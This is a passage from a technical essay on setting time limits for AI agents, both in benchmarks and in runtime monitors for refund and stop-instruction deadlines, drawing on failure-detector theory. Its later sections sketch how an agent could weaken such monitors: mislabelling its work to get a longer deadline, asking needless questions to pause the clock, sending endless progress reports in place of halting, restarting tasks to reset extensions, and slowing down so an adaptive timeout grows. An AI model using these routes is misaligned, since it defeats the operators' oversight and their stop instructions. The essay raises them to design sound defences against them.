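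Not every failure was due to lack of time, so raising the limit removed some differences between agents but not others. At the largest limit, few runs still timed out, except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models, yet the agents still left tasks unsolved. In most of the remaining failures, the agent had stopped by itself without a correct solution. Gemma 4 31B and the Qwen models solved many more tasks as the limit rose, but then levelled off below the stronger models.

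The limit can also cut off an agent that has already succeeded. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs that received a grade passed. These agents had solved the task but were still working, perhaps to check the result. Whether they met the deadline depends on whether it applies to producing a correct solution or to finishing the run. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data science, is stricter and records a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file.

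Researchers can easily check whether this choice affects a conclusion by scoring the same runs under other rules. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares ways of shortening a coding agent's record of its own work, and nine of its runs reached a 90-minute cap. The rule fixed in advance was to score what the agent had committed by then, which gave one method 24 successes. Two other reasonable rules gave it 22 and 25, and all the statistical tests came out the same way.

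### Still working is not the same as nearly finished

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 longer tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes. It graded each task in parts, gave each run a score between 0 and 1, and counted a task as solved at 0.95 or above. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score. Of the 660 unsolved runs classified by cause, 518 ended at the limit with the agent still working.

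The agents might still have failed those tasks with more time. The timed-out runs had average scores of 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. If scores grew steadily, a run at 0.35 after 90 minutes would need about four hours in total to reach 0.95, and a run at 0.10 would need more than 14. Progress may slow, though, because the last parts of a task can be the hardest. Ninety runs ended with a score between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as passed.

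A timeout can't distinguish an agent that is going round in circles from one that is making slow progress, because both are still working when the limit arrives, just as a log can't distinguish a slow refund confirmation from a forgotten one. The pass/fail results alone are compatible with an eventual success rate anywhere from 6%, if none of the 518 runs that timed out would have succeeded, to 73%, if all of them would have.

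The number of timeouts also partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute limit and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging. A task the model could comfortably finish in that time would not have been challenging enough.

More time would not have helped some of the other runs. In 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before the limit without having solved the task. On one legal task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87.

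A more direct test is to repeat the runs that timed out. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle different histories of the same specification, repeated 41 runs that had reached a 20-minute limit. All 41 finished when given 40 minutes. Of the 32 that could receive a valid score, 26 succeeded and 6 failed. Most of the original timeouts in this group therefore look like false alarms, at least for judging ability. But these were new attempts, so some of the agents might have finished within 20 minutes the second time. *SpecPath* also warns that a sample made up only of timed-out runs can't show what a longer limit would do in general.

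Sometimes the time limit hardly matters because few runs reach it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sets a limit of five hours, and 3.8% of runs reach it. Those runs scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, against 33.2 for the rest. Even if they had all gone on to perfect scores, the overall average would have risen by only about three points. Anyone who knows the share of runs that timed out and their average score can calculate the most that the limit could have lowered the overall score.

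A timeout shows that this agent, with this harness and on these servers, had not finished by the deadline. For a user who needs a report by noon, that may be all that matters. The timeout is much weaker evidence that the agent can't write the report, though partial scores and repeated runs can strengthen that evidence.

### The same limit on a slower machine

In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without the standard time and memory limits. They report that removing the limits improved results by roughly 5 to 10 points, though the gain varied a good deal between models. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for five of the models.

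| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

GPT-5.3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with the limits and behind it without them. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so neither order is certain, but a reader who saw only one column could easily have taken its order as settled. The weakest model gained almost nothing without the limits, which suggests its failures had little to do with time or memory.

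Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks. Gupta and colleagues name five that repeatedly timed out with the limits but that agents reliably solved without them. Each of the 89 tasks is worth about 1.1 points, so an agent that went from never solving those five to always solving them would gain 5.6 points, which is within the range they report. A few badly chosen limits can therefore account for a difference that looks like a general improvement.

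The experiment removed both kinds of limit at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the extra time. But delays outside the agent count against any wall-clock limit, and testers can add to these delays. If they run several tasks on one machine, the tasks share its network connection, so downloads take longer and each agent has less time to work.

Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. That is larger than the gap between some top leaderboard entries. Two laboratories can use the same 20-minute limit and still give their agents different amounts of useful time.

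### A limit that frontier models rarely reach

One response is to choose a limit so long that it seldom affects the result. Terminal-Bench 4.0 does this by giving every task eight hours. The team first ran the tasks with far more resources than the agents were likely to need, then chose a setting that was low enough to be practical and didn't change the final scores. Frontier models now rarely or never reach the time limit, so for them F≤8h solved is close to F solved.

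A limit that is generous for one agent can still constrain another that works through the same tasks less efficiently. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes, and it used 21.6 billion tokens over its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

The long limit also has drawbacks. A stuck agent can occupy a machine for eight hours before the tester learns anything, and the score no longer reflects speed, since a solution after five minutes counts the same as one after seven hours. The team treats any change to the resources as a new major version, so everyone has to run the agents again. This is sensible because scores from the old limit can't be converted into scores for the new one.

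### Scores at many limits

A tester can avoid relying on one number by reporting the score at several limits. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these results:

| Limit | Solved | Stopped without a solution | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 hours | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 70 | 28 | 2 |

A single score at 30 minutes would be 40%. The whole table shows that the agent is slow, that it can solve at least 70% of the tasks, and that extra time makes little difference after two hours. It also puts bounds on the share of tasks the agent would eventually solve. The lower bound is the share solved so far, and the upper bound adds the share of runs still working. These bounds narrow from 40% and 90% at 30 minutes to 70% and 72% at four hours.

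The column of unfinished runs shows how many failures could still become successes. If the number of solved tasks stopped rising at 70 while 25 agents were still working, the tester couldn't rule out a later improvement. With only two still working, nearly all the failures are final.

The steeper the curve is at the chosen limit, the more the verdict depends on that choice. In this example, moving the limit from 30 minutes to an hour adds 20 points, while moving it from two hours to four adds only 2. *TML-Bench* reports results at 4, 10 and 20 minutes because making a quick first attempt and improving it gradually are different abilities.

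*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for six current models on 26 engineering tasks, including designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. It scored each result on a scale rather than as pass or fail. The full time limits ranged from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8, and the shortest limit for each task was 1/128 of its full limit.

Which model did better at engineering depended on the time limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, which is one hour for an eight-hour task. The two were level at a quarter of the full time, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit.

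The curves also differed in shape. Each doubling of the limit added about five points for the two GPT models. For the two Claude models, a doubling added about two points at the shortest limits and about ten at the longest. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained only about 11 points over the whole range, so a different limit would have changed their scores much less than the other models' scores.

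Rerunning every agent at each limit takes a lot of compute. For reasoning tasks, *AlphaDiana* instead rescores one set of runs at 17 limits below the original, up to 9,300 seconds, and counts any correct answer that came after the limit as a failure. This works if the agent would have done the same things under a shorter limit.

That assumption can fail when an agent knows its limit, as it does in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Cole and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Rescoring the eight-hour runs with a four-hour cutoff would leave those 38 results unchanged and so miss most of the limit's effect. A limit can therefore affect scores even if no agent reaches it.

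A tester can combine runs that had different limits by using the Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that may end an episode at any step up to the 20th. An agent that never ends the episode is "censored" at step 20, meaning testers know only that it had not done so by then.

Suppose ten runs had a 30-minute limit and ten had a one-hour limit, and four in each group solved the task within 30 minutes. The other six in the first group ran out of time, while three of the other six in the second group solved the task before the hour was up. Counting every unfinished run as a failure gives a success rate of 11 out of 20, or 55%. The Kaplan–Meier method instead multiplies the chance of being unsolved after 30 minutes, 12/20, by the chance of staying unsolved for the next 30, 3/6. This gives a 30% chance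 of being unsolved after an hour, so the estimated success rate is 70%.

This estimate assumes the runs with the shorter limit would have continued like the others, which is reasonable if the tester assigned the limits at random. An agent that stops with a wrong answer should stay in the calculation as unsolved, because treating it as censored would assume it might still succeed. The method can't extend the curve past one hour, since no run in the example lasted longer.

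## How can the number be set, and how many false alarms will it cause?

A tester can report scores at several deadlines, but a monitor that alerts someone about an unconfirmed refund needs just one. A short deadline triggers alarms about confirmations that are late but harmless, while a long one means that a customer whose confirmation will never come waits longer before anyone notices.

The number of false alarms depends on how long the agent normally takes. Let F(d) be the share of answered requests whose response comes within d seconds, so that 1 − F(d) is the share whose response comes later. If late responses do no harm, then

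expected false alarms = number of answered requests × (1 − F(d))

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 refunds a day and never confirms 10 of them. Of the other 9,990, 99% get their confirmation within 60 seconds and 99.9% within 300 seconds. With a 60-second deadline, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms a day alongside the 10 true ones, so 9% of its alarms are true. With a 300-second deadline, it raises about 10 false alarms, and 50% are true.

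The monitor catches all ten omissions with either deadline, because a confirmation that never comes misses both. With the longer deadline, staff learn of each omission four minutes later.

The share of true alarms also depends on how many refunds the agent never confirms. The table varies that number, out of 10,000 refunds, and keeps the response times the same.

| Refunds never confirmed | True alarms at 60 seconds | True alarms at 300 seconds |
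|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 91% |

If a new version of the agent forgets one refund a day instead of ten but works at the same speed, only one in eleven of the 300-second alarms will be real. The alarms will be less informative even though the agent has improved.

The formula doesn't suit a stop instruction, because an alarm is correct when the agent misses the deadline, even if the agent halts ten minutes later.

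### The cheapest deadline

An operator who can put rough costs on the two kinds of harm can calculate a deadline. Let p be the probability that the agent never responds to a request, a the cost of one false alarm, and b the cost of each second that an omission goes unnoticed. The expected cost per request is

C(d) = (1 − p) · a · (1 − F(d)) + p · b · d

The first term is the cost of false alarms, and the second is the cost of waiting d seconds to discover an omission.

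Now consider extending the deadline by one second. This avoids a false alarm for every response that arrives during that second, which saves about (1 − p) · a · f(d), where f is the density of the response times (the rate at which F rises). It also delays the discovery of omissions by a second, which costs p · b. The two balance when

(1 − p) · a · f(d) = p · b

This condition gives a minimum cost only where f is falling. If the email system needs ten seconds to send anything, f rises before it falls, and the condition may hold at two points. The cost is at a peak at the point where f is rising, so the operator would save money by moving the deadline in either direction.

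Take an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 seconds, in which every further second has the same chance of bringing the confirmation, however long the customer has already waited. Its density is f(d) = (1/20) · e^(−d/20), and solving the condition for d gives

d = 20 · ln((1 − p) · a / (20 · p · b))

With p = 0.001, a = 1 and b = 0.01, the formula takes the logarithm of 4,995 and gives a best deadline of about 170 seconds. These values count a false alarm as equal to a 100-second delay in noticing one omission. The table shows the loss from false alarms and delays under several deadlines, for 10,000 refunds a day.

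| Deadline | False alarms | Cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 497 | 6 | 503 |
| 130 seconds | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| 170 seconds | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| 210 seconds | 0.3 | 21 | 21 |
| 300 seconds | 0.003 | 30 | 30 |

An operator who is unsure should err toward a longer deadline. A deadline 40 seconds too long adds about 2 to the daily cost, while one 40 seconds too short adds about 9. This is because false alarms grow exponentially as the deadline shrinks, while the cost of delay grows only in proportion to the deadline.

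If each second of delay is ten times as costly (b = 0.1), the best deadline falls to about 124 seconds, and false alarms rise from 2 a day to 20. A tenfold change in any of the costs moves the deadline by 46 seconds, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough with this distribution. But if b is more than about 50, the formula gives a negative number, so the best deadline is zero and the operator should act at once without waiting for the agent. That could be right for a stop instruction to an agent that is deleting files.

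The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on what the alarm triggers. Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) compares two ways of treating a process that a monitor wrongly suspects of having crashed. The Isis system removed the process from its groups, in effect forcing it to crash. Too many such mistakes could shut down the whole system, so Isis needed a timeout near the worst case, and the version in use at the time waited more than ten seconds. In Chandra and Toueg's own approach, other processes treat the suspicion as a hint, and a mistake can only slow them down. Chandra and Toueg would therefore set timeouts closer to the average case.

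The same applies to the refund agent. If an alarm only sends the agent a reminder, a false alarm does little harm. If it restarts the agent and interrupts its work for other customers, a false alarm might do 100 times as much harm, and the best deadline rises from 170 seconds to about 262. An operator could use both deadlines, sending a reminder at the earlier one and restarting the agent at the later one.

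The harm from a delay often grows unevenly. If customers don't worry about a missing confirmation for ten minutes and then start to phone, the first ten minutes do almost no harm. The operator can then work backwards from the point where the calls start. If staff need two minutes to send a confirmation by hand, a deadline of eight minutes gives them time to prevent most of the calls. The operator can set this deadline without data on the agent's speed, although F still determines how many false alarms it will cause.

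### How many runs a percentile needs

An operator who wants at most one false alarm per 1,000 answered requests needs to know the 99.9th percentile of the response times. A simple method is to record many response times and use the longest as the deadline. This deadline is too short only if every recorded time falls below the 99.9th percentile. Each has a 0.999 chance of doing so, so if the n times are independent, the deadline is too short with probability 0.999ⁿ.

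To make that probability at most 5%, n must be at least log(0.05)/log(0.999), which rounds up to 2,995. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives the general formula, n = log(α)/log(p), where p is the percentile as a fraction and 1 − α is the confidence. A manufacturer can use it to show that a high percentage of its products meet a specification.

| Percentile | Responses needed for 95% confidence |
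|---|---|
| 95th | 59 |
| 99th | 299 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 |
| 99.99th | 29,956 |

With only 100 responses, there is less than a 10% chance that the longest exceeds the 99.9th percentile.

The refund agent produces 2,995 responses in about seven hours. A research agent that writes 20 reports a day would need five months to produce that many, and its developer may well have replaced the model by then. Assuming a particular shape for the distribution reduces the data needed, but the assumption matters most in the tail, where the operator has the fewest observations to check it.

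The longest observed response is also an unstable choice of deadline, because it varies from sample to sample. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), a simulated sample of 59 values had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples of the same size had a larger one. For the exponential response times with a mean of 20 seconds, the 99.9th percentile is 138 seconds, but the longest of 2,995 responses has a 90% chance of falling between 138 and 220 seconds.

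With more data, an operator can set a steadier deadline. About 4,700 responses are enough to use the second-longest response time at the same level of confidence, and with still more, the operator can use the third-longest. The statistician Samuel Wilks described this method in 1941. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises it as conservative, because the limit has to be one of the observed values and is often more extreme than necessary. A deadline set this way will therefore often cause fewer false alarms than planned, but omissions will be discovered later.

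All these figures assume independent responses, and 2,995 refunds from one afternoon are not independent if they share a slow server. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) measured response times from model providers once an hour for five days. The times varied by a factor of up to 69 with the question and answer length held fixed. They also differed between dates and regions. For the same Llama model, the standard deviation was 135% of the mean in Wisconsin and 43% in South Carolina. A sample taken over several weeks, at different hours and from each region the agent serves, is more useful than a larger one from a single day.

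The monitor can also distort its own data. If an enforcer sends a standard confirmation at 60 seconds, the log can't show when the agent would have sent its own, so it contains no response times above 60 seconds. The operator has to measure these longer times before switching the enforcer on, or leave it off for a random sample of refunds.

### Long tails and changing agents

Real agents' times tend to have longer tails than the exponential distribution, in which the 95th percentile is 4.3 times the median. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured ratios of up to 6.6, even on servers that were not overloaded. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found heavy tails across ten applications. In half of them, work outside the language model, such as searches and database operations, took most of the time.

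Tool call durations can be more extreme. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 4.9% of Claude's tool calls in coding sessions lasted more than a minute, and that these calls took up 92% of all tool time. If the durations followed an exponential distribution with the same share of calls over a minute, those calls would take up only about 20% of the time.

The refund example that opened this section also has a long tail. Raising the deadline fivefold, from 60 seconds to 300, cuts the share of late confirmations tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose this pattern continues, so that 0.01% take more than 1,500 seconds. An operator who chose a 170-second deadline by assuming an exponential distribution would expect 2 false alarms a day and get about 22.

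With this tail, the deadline with the lowest penalty is about 221 seconds under the original penalties and about 86 seconds if the penalty for delay is ten times as large, so the choice of penalties matters much more than in the exponential case. The longest observed response also becomes almost useless as a deadline, because the longest of 2,995 responses has a 90% chance of falling anywhere between 5 and 86 minutes.

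In the XPerf measurements, the tail comes mainly from agents that have stopped making progress but keep calling the model and its tools. An operator may want an alarm about such an agent even if the agent eventually finishes, so counting that alarm as false makes a long deadline look better than it is.

A good estimate can also go out of date. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn lengths rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, and the median fluctuated between 40 and 55 seconds. Someone who set a 25-minute deadline in October and then watched only the median would have missed the growing number of turns that ran past the deadline.

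The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that new models were not the only cause. Users may have been giving the agent more ambitious tasks. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, possibly because the user base had doubled and the new users brought different work. The way a company serves a model can also matter. For example, a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produced output 2.5 times as quickly as the ordinary mode. An operator should therefore re-estimate the deadline when the model, serving mode or customers change, not only when the agent gets a new version.

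Counting false alarms is an easy way to check whether the agent has slowed down. If a monitor normally raises 10 a day and the alarms are independent, it will seldom raise more than 20 by chance. If it raises 40 and the confirmations do arrive later, the agent has probably become slower.

### Slack and headroom

Terminal-Bench's maintainers had to set time limits for 89 tasks without having thousands of runs of each. According to the Terminal-Bench release note (2026), eight tasks in version 2.0 had resource limits too tight for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised each overly tight limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program had needed.

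They considered tuning each limit separately, but that would have required repeated runs at many settings and added another subjective choice. They also wanted to stay close to the contributors' original limits, because a task's difficulty depends partly on the resources allowed. The fixed factor lets anyone check whether a limit follows the rule.

However, the rule guarantees only that the task is possible in the time allowed. A reference solution already contains the answer, while an agent has to work it out, try things and correct its mistakes. This helps explain why so many runs on version 2.1 still timed out. A factor of 1.5 also doesn't account for how much response times vary. If the operator of the refund agent multiplied a typical refund time of 20 seconds by 1.5 to set a 30-second deadline, 22% of confirmations would miss it under the exponential distribution, causing more than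 2,200 false alarms a day.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead based its eight-hour limit on how much time agents needed when they had plenty. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the maximum output length.

An operator can copy this method by running the agent for a few weeks with no deadline, or a very long one, and then choosing a deadline beyond which few verdicts change. This takes more runs than the 1.5-times rule, but it directly measures how the deadline affects verdicts. Eight hours makes sense for a benchmark because a wrongly failed run distorts the score, while a stuck run wastes only machine time, so a is large and b is small in the cost formula. Delay matters more when a customer is waiting for a refund, and a single deadline long enough for the slowest kind of request would delay the discovery of omissions in all the others.

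### Timeouts that grow after each mistake

Chandra and Toueg's failure detector doesn't need a good initial estimate, because it lengthens its timeout after each mistake. Each process keeps a separate timeout for every other process. When it receives a message from a process it had wrongly suspected of having crashed, it adds one unit to the timeout for that process. Tran and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof for this detector.

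Suppose the timeout starts at 60 seconds, grows by one second per mistake, and no message from a working process takes more than 90 seconds. The detector can then make at most 30 mistakes about that process before its timeout is long enough. Chandra and Toueg prove that the mistakes eventually stop as long as some limit on delays exists, even if nobody knows the limit and it holds only after some unknown time.

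The method is easy to apply to refunds. If a confirmation arrives after the deadline, the alarm was false, and the monitor lengthens its deadline. A true omission never produces a late confirmation, so it never lengthens the deadline.

Long-tailed response times, though, have no upper limit, so the false alarms never stop. If the deadline starts at 60 seconds and grows by one second after each false alarm, it would reach about two minutes after one day and seven minutes after a month. The monitor would then still be raising about six false alarms a day.

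The deadline also never shrinks. If a server is slow for one afternoon, the deadline can lengthen permanently, and every later omission then takes longer to discover. The rule also treats every late response as the monitor's mistake, which is a problem with AI agents. If an update makes the agent put off its confirmations until it has finished other work, the monitor gives it more time. The operator should therefore cap the deadline at the longest harmless delay. Lengthening the deadline for a stop instruction after a late halt would defeat the deadline's purpose.

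### Measuring more than the error rate

Chandra and Toueg's guarantees are about what happens eventually. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, point out that a detector could meet such guarantees while taking an hour to notice a crash, which would be useless to many applications. They propose three measures:

- Detection time is the time from a crash until the detector suspects the process for good.
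- Mistake recurrence time is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration is the time the detector takes to correct a false suspicion.

Two detectors with the same accuracy can interrupt people at very different rates. Suppose one is right for 12 minutes and then wrong for 4, over and over, while another is right for 3 minutes and then wrong for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many separate mistakes, so it is much worse if every mistake interrupts somebody.

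For the refund monitor, the detection time is the deadline. A false alarm starts every 14 minutes on average with the 60-second deadline, and every 2.4 hours with the 300-second deadline. The mistake duration is the time from the false alarm to the confirmation. With exponential response times, it averages 20 seconds whatever the deadline. With the long tail, it averages more than two minutes for the 60-second deadline and nearly 12 minutes for the 300-second one. The longer deadline therefore produces fewer false alarms, but with the long tail, staff wait longer to find out that each one was false.

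Chen and colleagues also improved the detector. In the common design, the monitor starts a timer when it receives a heartbeat and raises an alarm if the timer runs out before the next one arrives. If one heartbeat travels unusually fast, the timer starts early and the next heartbeat is more likely to be late. If the last heartbeat before a crash is unusually slow, the monitor detects the crash late. Their design sets each deadline by when the process sends the heartbeat, which requires synchronised clocks or a modified version of the method. Counting from the refund's timestamp has a similar benefit for a refund monitor.

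An operator can then calculate the settings from the desired performance. In one example, Chen and colleagues require the detector to notice a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. They assume the network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. Their procedure has the monitored process send a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and sets a deadline 20.03 seconds after each is sent. By that deadline the process has sent two more heartbeats, so the detector wrongly suspects a crash only if all three are lost or late.

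A refund monitor can't match this performance, because the agent sends only one confirmation. If that confirmation is late, no other message can show that it is coming. Regular progress messages would help reveal a crash, but the stuck agents in the XPerf measurements kept making calls, so activity alone is weak evidence that a response will come.

The procedure also works when the full distribution of delays is unknown. For any distribution with mean m and variance V, the share of delays longer than t is at most V/(V + (t − m)²), provided that t is greater than m. If response times have a mean and standard deviation of 20 seconds, at most 0.1% exceed 652 seconds. If the distribution is in fact exponential, a deadline of 138 seconds would have been enough, and the longer one delays the detection of every omission by more than eight minutes. The bound also requires a finite variance, which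 the long-tailed example doesn't have if its pattern continues forever.

For networks whose behaviour changes between busy and quiet hours, they suggest re-estimating the loss rate, mean and variance from the most recent heartbeats and recalculating the settings. Unlike the timeout that only grows, this timeout can shrink again when the network recovers. An AI agent's timeout still needs the cap on harmless delay, because an agent that slows down gradually would otherwise lengthen its own deadline.

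## What if the right deadline depends on the situation?

A one-second deadline for obeying a stop instruction, G(stop → F≤1s halted), can be too long or too short, depending on what the agent is doing. Suppose the agent will send a payment in 0.3 seconds. If it halts after 0.8 seconds, it meets the deadline, but the money has gone. Now suppose it is halfway through a database migration, which copies customer records into a new format, and needs 20 seconds to undo what it has done so far. If it halts within a second, it leaves a database that neither the old nor the new version of the company's software can read.

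No single deadline works for both requests. The payment needs one under 0.3 seconds and the migration needs one of at least 20 seconds, so any deadline in between is wrong for both. A cost-minimising deadline doesn't help either, because it balances false alarms against delays over many similar requests, and these two aren't similar. The operator needs a requirement in which the deadline can vary.

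### A table of deadlines

The simplest repair is to list the cases and give each its own deadline:

G(stop ∧ paying → F≤0.2s halted)

G(stop ∧ migrating → F≤60s halted)

G(stop ∧ ¬paying ∧ ¬migrating → F≤5s halted)

Each line is a bounded response requirement, so the three together are still a safety property. Without the last line, an agent doing something nobody had listed would have no deadline. If the agent is paying and migrating at the same time, the first two lines both apply, and the shorter deadline forces it to abandon the migration.

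These formulas set the deadline according to what the agent is doing when the stop instruction arrives. An agent that is migrating at that moment has 60 seconds to halt, and it could start a new payment ten seconds in. The operator should add a rule that no payment may start between a stop instruction and the halt.

A short deadline may also be impossible to meet. Ye and Tan note that halting a model call midway would require support from the model's provider. Software in front of the payment tool can still refuse the payment while the model call runs.

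Regulators of automated driving have considered a similar table. GlobalAutoRegs' *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015) describes a plan to give drivers between 2 and 4 seconds to take over from automatic steering, depending on whether the car was in a straight lane, in a curve, changing lanes or about to collide. Each row added to such a table is another deadline to justify, and working-group notes from GlobalAutoRegs record a dispute over these numbers. Sweden had concerns about them and the Netherlands thought they might be too low, while OICA, which represents car makers, thought four seconds should be enough.

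A table also depends on somebody classifying the case correctly. If the agent reports its own case, it can get 60 seconds instead of 5 by describing ordinary work as a migration. Having the monitor infer the case from the running tool is safer, but the same command-line tool can delete a temporary file or alter a live database.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), on controlling AI agents while they run, argues that too much restriction has drawbacks but is reversible, because a person can review a blocked action and allow it, whereas too little restriction lets through harm that nobody can undo. This favours making the shortest deadline the default for unclear cases. The migration is an exception, because cutting it short may also do permanent damage.

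### Deadlines that come with the request

Sometimes the request itself contains the deadline, as when a user orders a report within two hours. Some temporal logics can store the current time in a variable and compare it with a later time. If "x." stores the time in x, and order(m) is an order that allows m minutes, the requirement is

G x.(order(m) → F y.(report ∧ y ≤ x + m))

For an order at 14:00 with m = 120, x is 14:00 and the report must arrive at some time y no later than 16:00.

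This is a safety property even though no single number bounds every wait. One user may allow a minute and another a year, but each order has a finite m, so the log will reach x + m as long as time keeps passing. The deadlines can differ, but a monitor must have each one, and a promptness requirement doesn't provide them.

Xiao and colleagues built the necessary memory into ContrAgent, which can save an argument from one tool call and check it against a later call.

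Getting m out of ordinary language is the hard part. "By Friday" depends on the time zone, and "as soon as you can" contains no number. If the agent interprets the phrase, it is again choosing its own deadline, so it is better to give the deadline a separate field on the order form. An agent that passes work to a helper agent also writes the helper's order, and could allow it any amount of time. The operator can prevent this by requiring the helper's deadline to be no later than the agent's own.

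### Waiting for tools and people

An operator may want the deadline to apply only if other people do their part. Suppose refunds need a supervisor's approval:

G(ask → F≤1h answer) → G(request → F≤2h refund)

The left side is an assumption about the supervisor, and the right side is what the agent guarantees if that assumption holds. Because the assumption covers the whole trace, it becomes false if the supervisor takes 61 minutes over a single answer on Monday, and the agent is then not required to issue any refunds for the rest of the week.

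A supervisor's late answer can even cancel an agent's earlier violation. Under Xiao and colleagues' definitions, a broken guarantee counts as "fail" only while the assumption may still hold. Suppose the agent misses a refund deadline at noon, and in the afternoon the supervisor takes too long to answer an unrelated question. The delay breaks the assumption, so the verdict changes from "fail" to "idle" and stays there. An operator who uses such contracts should therefore keep every "fail" verdict, not just the last verdict of the session.

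Pausing the clock is a more precise excuse, because it affects only the request that is waiting. A request's active time is the time since it arrived, minus any time the agent spent waiting for the supervisor. The agent must issue each refund within d of active time. With d = 10 minutes, suppose a request arrives at 12:00, the agent asks the supervisor at 12:04, the supervisor answers at 12:50, and the agent issues the refund at 12:55. The customer waited 55 minutes, but only nine were active, so the agent met the deadline.

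If the supervisor never answers, the active time stays at four minutes forever. The refund never comes, so the trace violates the requirement, but no finite prefix shows the violation. A deadline on a pausing clock is therefore not a safety property by itself, just as a deadline on an ordinary clock isn't one if that clock can get stuck. The operator can fix this by capping the total pause for each request at w. The refund is then due within d + w of ordinary time.

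The agent may also be able to cause the pause. If each question to the supervisor stops the clock, an agent that asks one needless question after another never runs out of time. An overcautious model might do this without trying to cheat. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* similarly objects to systems that automatically relax a threshold after a violation, because anyone who can trigger the relaxation can weaken the rule. It proposes notifying a person and never letting the system change the threshold by itself.

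The operator could choose to pause the clock only for delays that the agent can't start, such as an outage at the bank, but that would exclude questions to the supervisor, many of which are legitimate. The limit w is more practical because nobody has to judge whether a question was necessary. For a stop instruction, the clock shouldn't pause for the agent's own tools, or the agent could put off stopping for three hours by starting a three-hour tool call.

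### Extensions for progress

An agent that is undoing a long migration could earn more time by showing that it is still working. It must respond or report progress within d, and each report gives it another d. Let F(0,d] p mean that p holds at some later entry, at most d from now. For one request at a time, with progress reports only while the request is open, the requirement is

G((trigger ∨ progress) → F(0,d] (response ∨ progress))

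The interval excludes the present entry because each progress report would otherwise satisfy the obligation it had just created.

This is a safety property for the same reason as bounded response. If a trigger or progress report is not followed within d by a response or a new report, nothing later can repair the violation.

However, the requirement doesn't imply that the response ever comes. Take a trace with a trigger at time 0, progress reports at d, 2d, 3d and so on, and no response. Every report arrives within d of the event before it, so the trace satisfies the requirement. An agent told to halt could likewise satisfy it without ever halting, by reporting every few seconds that it was nearly done.

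A cap on the number of extensions restores a total bound. Suppose that only the first n progress reports after a trigger count. Then the response comes within (n + 1)·d:

1. Let the trigger occur at time t, and let m be the number of reports that count, so m ≤ n.
2. The first of these comes within d of the trigger, and each later one comes within d of the one before. The last therefore comes no later than t + m·d.
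3. No further report counts, so the response must come within the next d. That is no later than t + (m + 1)·d, which is at most t + (n + 1)·d.

An agent that reports at d, 2d, ..., n·d and responds at (n + 1)·d uses all the time available, so the bound can't be any smaller.

With d = 10 minutes and n = 5, the agent must finish within an hour. A single one-hour deadline allows the same total time, but a crashed agent could go unnoticed for an hour, while the extension rule reveals its silence after ten minutes.

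The count of extensions has to carry over when an agent restarts a task. Otherwise the agent could abandon the task, try again and receive five new extensions, and the total time would have no limit. *ADF-EA* (2026), an architecture for agents that operate devices, has rules for retries and repairs that preserve unresolved obligations and remaining budgets. An operator could treat unused extensions as one of these budgets.

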